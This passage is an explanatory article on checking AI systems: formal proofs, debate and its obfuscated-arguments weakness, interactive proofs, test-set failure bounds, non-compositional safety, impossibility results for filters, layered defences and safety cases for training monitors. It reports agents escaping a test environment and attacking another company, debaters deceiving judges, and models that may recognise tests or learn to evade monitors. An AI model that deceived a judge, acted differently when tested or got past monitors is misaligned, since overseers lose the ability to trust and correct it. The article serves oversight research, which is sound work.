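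Many results also have no complete Lean proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics written by AI, and 22 of its 121 problems in theoretical computer science were not fully verified. Chen and colleagues completed the verification of three of these, one of which required about a hundred verified intermediate claims. Outside mathematics and software, most of what people ask of a model, such as a fair summary, has no formal statement to prove.

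### Debate before a judge

When nobody can write a formal proof, two models can debate the answer in front of a judge. The debaters have opposing goals and only one can win, unlike in the panels that discuss a question and then vote.

Suppose a model claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total, and a judge has time for only a few additions. An opponent disputes the total. The first model must then give a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the original claim. If the original total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The models repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds a single number is left, which the judge can compare with the list, having done 20 additions instead of 999,999.

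Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It includes all of NP and probably much more.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is right about the last small step. The only experiment at the time was a basic one with images of handwritten digits. Irving and his colleagues called debate in ordinary language a proposal, and they warned that training could be unsafe even if the debaters it eventually produced were honest.

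The assumption about computing power fails first. In the example, the opponent can add up half a million numbers, so it always knows which half is wrong. But suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the claim is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one, so it will probably challenge a true claim and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

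*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a form of debate that an honest model can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

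### Debate with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one, and the prover must show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

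Take the ten ranges again, and suppose that exactly one contains a factor but neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low. If the claim is true, the prover gains 0.1 (1 minus 0.9), and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. The dishonest prover can profit only if it has more information than the estimator about where the factor is.

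The general proof shows that a suitable estimator always exists. It starts with rough probabilities and keeps adjusting them wherever the prover can tell them from the truth, until the prover has almost no advantage left on average. The prover's expected payoff then satisfies two limits:

honest prover with a suitable argument: payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover: average payoff ≤ (share of right answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

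Here d is the number of times the argument is broken down, and η is an error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability up to ρ × ε.

Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so doubt about the conclusion can be at most four times the doubt about each study, and ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps is much more fragile. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, it could be certain that exactly one of them is wrong and the proof fails, so ρ is 100.

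An honest prover may therefore lose with a correct but fragile argument. The limit on dishonest provers doesn't depend on this condition, which Brown-Cohen and his colleagues call ρ-stability, so the method can wrongly reject correct arguments and still protect against accepting incorrect ones. Long chains of exact steps are better suited to Lean.

The theorem is also far from practical use. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, it guarantees a prover that is always right an average payoff of only about 0.004, while the payoff from a single debate can be around 1. A developer would have to detect that small average among large random variations. The estimator needs only modestly more computation than the prover if there are few subclaims, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

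Theorems can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

### What the theorems assume about people and training

In all of these debates, somebody has to judge the last small claim, and the proofs assume that judgement is correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) challenges this assumption. Splitting a question into small parts may make some biases less harmful, but if a judge reliably misreads one type of claim, a dishonest debater can steer the argument toward claims of that type.

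The theorems also assume models that already play debate well. Training has to produce that skill, and a model that wins because its opponent missed an easy objection hasn't shown that its answer is correct. Most experiments so far have used language models as both debaters and judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in them that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. But accuracy on these datasets doesn't show that the debaters would have found the best dishonest arguments, which the guarantee requires.

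An honest debate can still cause harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow every rule and still reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private. The theorems cover only whether the judge reaches the right answer, not what else the debaters write.

### One prover and a verifier

A verifier can sometimes do without a second debater by asking questions that a dishonest model can't reliably answer. One example is the earlier problem of deciding whether two graphs have different structures. The verifier may be unable to tell, but a more powerful model, again called the prover, can convince it as follows:

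1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, then moves and renames its points.
2. It shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from.
3. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts only if every answer is right.

If the graphs differ in structure, a capable prover can always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, and the prover can only guess. It will guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. This holds no matter how capable the prover is, as long as it can't see the verifier's random choices.

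Such a procedure is called an interactive proof. The theory of debate represents human judgement as an outside source of answers that a computation can consult. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient interactive proofs with a single prover to computations of this kind. The claim still has to be precise enough to determine the verifier's questions.

Prover-verifier games apply the idea to machine learning. Developers train one model, the prover, to produce answers that a verifier can check. The verifier is often a trained model too. Researchers have used this approach both to make answers easier to follow and to show that they are correct. But a trained verifier makes mistakes, and the prover learns from whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. The one-in-a-million figure for the fixed graph procedure doesn't apply to a verifier that has learned its own rules.

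### Bounds from a test set

Most checkers have no theorem behind them, so a developer has to test them. Suppose a system has an unknown failure rate p. It gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 1,000 trials, that limit is 0.3%. A test with a few failures can still establish the same limit, but it needs more trials.

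| Failures in n trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

The calculation assumes that whoever grades the trials recognises every failure, and that the developer decided on the test beforehand. If a developer repairs the system after a failure and runs the same trials again, a clean result is weak evidence. Testing many versions also raises the chance that one passes by luck. A version whose true failure rate is 3/n has a 5% chance of passing n trials. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

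The most fragile assumption is that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. A weaker guarantee still holds if the developer can limit how much the inputs change. For example, if no input becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so an upper bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. The test provides no bound for inputs that could never have appeared in it, and such inputs often arise when a company offers the system in a new language or gives an agent a new tool.

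The bound is almost meaningless against an adversary. If the system fails on 0.1% of inputs, someone who tries 3,000 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding a failure, and can then reuse that input to raise the failure rate on their own requests to 100%. A developer can still test the system against people who are trying to make it fail, but the result depends on their skill and how long they try.

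### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

A system can still fail when its developer has good evidence about every component, because guarantees about the parts don't automatically hold for the whole. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that whoever has both u₁ and u₂ can also do f. If one agent has u₁ and another has u₂, each passes a separate safety check because neither can do f alone, but together they can.

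For instance, u₁ could be the ability to enter a payment, u₂ the ability to approve one, and f the ability to send the company's money to any account. Businesses often give the first two abilities to different people for this reason. A filter that checks one action at a time could miss the danger even with a single agent, if it lets the agent enter a payment in the morning and approve one in the afternoon.

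The failure depends on a rule that needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, anything the two agents could reach together could also be reached by at least one of them alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

An example this small proves only that separate checks aren't enough in general. Spera acknowledges that the effect is not mathematically new and that security researchers have studied similar combinations for decades. He examined 900 recorded tasks in which agents used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed more than one capability at once. Most of these dependencies were everyday ones, not dangerous ones, so the figure doesn't show how often real systems are unsafe. Two of the four planned datasets were still missing. Spera has filed a provisional patent on the method.

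In his model, a fast program can list everything the combined system can reach. Because adding a capability never removes another, a single check of the whole system also covers every smaller group of its agents. But the program finds only combinations that somebody has written down as rules, and nobody has a complete list of such rules for agents that can run arbitrary commands.

Guarantees about the parts of a system combine into a guarantee about the whole when something checks the connection between the parts. When Chen and colleagues' system splits a theorem into smaller claims, Lean must first confirm that the claims together imply the theorem. Proving every claim then proves the theorem.

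### Why no filter works for every model

A company may want to use a powerful model it doesn't trust and rely on a filter for safety. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no filter can ensure safety for every possible model. In the paper's main theorem, the filter reads prompts and runs much faster than the model. The filter's developers can try prompts on the model beforehand, but the filter can't see inside the model, and it has to let ordinary prompts through.

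The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers. Ball and colleagues construct an artificial model for which telling a harmful prompt from an innocent one is as hard as solving such a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it, but the filter doesn't. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles but haven't proved that there is no shortcut to solving them.

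Other versions of the theorem give the filter more computation and change the assumptions. "Polynomial" in the table means that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

| What the filter reads | Computation allowed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model uses | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts, when the model and a malicious user share a secret | Polynomial | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
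| Prompts, when the model has a public encryption key | Polynomial | Public-key encryption is secure |
| Prompts and outputs | Polynomial, even if more than the model uses | Time-lock puzzles exist |

The last result requires a definition of harm that no efficient program can apply. This definition is meant to represent outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

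The assumption that the filter is much faster than the model is realistic, since Anthropic's filter uses about 1% as much computation as the model it guards. A slower second stage wouldn't help with prompts that the fast first stage didn't flag. But Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs are contrived. A company can't use a theorem that some model defeats every such filter to estimate how often its own filter fails on its own model. The theorem also doesn't apply to filters that read a model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does.

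Ball and colleagues' proof shows that nobody can guarantee that a filter outside the model is safe without assuming something about the model. They conclude more broadly that safety can't come from such filters, but the proof doesn't establish that.

### When layers multiply

Developers usually answer such objections by saying that they don't depend on one filter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or alert somebody. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says this showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors them whenever employees use them with tools.

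The impossibility theorems don't contradict this approach. They rule out a guarantee for every model, but a second layer can still stop some of what the first one misses. For three layers, the share of bad outputs that gets through is

(share missed by the first) × (share of those missed by the second) × (share of the rest missed by the third)

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of bad outputs when tested alone. If their misses were independent, 0.1% of bad outputs would get past all three. But if the second layer misses half of what gets past the first, and the third misses 80% of what gets past both, the true figure is 10% × 50% × 80% = 4%, which is 40 times as high.

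Multiplying the separate miss rates assumes, as with two checkers, that the misses are independent. That is more plausible when the layers fail for different reasons. For example, the protection from disconnecting a network doesn't depend on whether a monitoring model understands what an agent is doing. But even very different layers can share a weakness, such as running on the same computer when an agent gains control of it.

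If each layer can block an output by itself, the combined system never misses more than its best layer does. This holds whether or not the layers' misses are independent, but in the example it guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 10%. It also doesn't apply to arrangements such as Claude Code's auto mode, where the second stage can overrule the first.

Testing the layers one after another doesn't save much work. Suppose the first layer misses 1% of bad outputs, and the developer wants to show that the second misses no more than 1% of those. The developer needs about 300 bad outputs that got past the first layer, and has to run about 30,000 bad outputs through it to get them. Testing both layers together would also take about 30,000.

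An adversary who searches for outputs that pass every layer can make all of these rates irrelevant. Extra layers then help by making the search longer and giving the operator more chances to notice it.

### What a safety case would need to show about a checker

A developer who wants to rely on such evidence has to explain how it supports the conclusion. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

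In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development.

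According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend a live monitor that misses few misaligned actions, with alerts that can call a member of staff and automatically pause the training run. They also recommend that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which the work can't go ahead. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

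Suppose a developer wants to claim that a monitor will catch at least 99% of a model's attempts to leave its sandbox during a training run. Supporting this claim with 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch about 300 independent attempts without a miss. Real attempts should be rare, so the developer has to stage most of them and then argue that the staged attempts are at least as hard to detect as real ones. That argument fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

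The model also changes as it trains. A test in the first week is weak evidence of how the model will behave in the sixth, so the developer has to repeat it at intervals, and the safety case has to specify how much training may take place before the results are out of date.

The case must also show that training hasn't taught the model to get past the monitor. OpenAI therefore recommends that the automated graders used in training not have access to the step-by-step reasoning that a monitor reads. A monitor that has influenced the reward, even indirectly, needs new tests on the trained model.

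Detection doesn't prevent damage if the response comes too late. The developer would have to measure how long the system takes to pause an agent after a suspicious action, and compare that with how long the agent needs to do damage. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, which lets investigators find out later what the monitor missed.

A theorem could replace some of these tests. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such an argument, in which success in debate is evidence that a model is honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* notes that this inference needs further assumptions about training and deployment, which the developer would also have to find evidence for.

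If a single escape could cause serious harm, stopping 99% of attempts isn't enough. To show that the monitor stops 99.99%, a developer would have to run about 30,000 test attempts at every stage of training, and the monitor would have to catch them all. A developer who can't run that many tests has to base more of the safety case on restrictions that work even when the monitor fails, such as keeping the training system off the internet.
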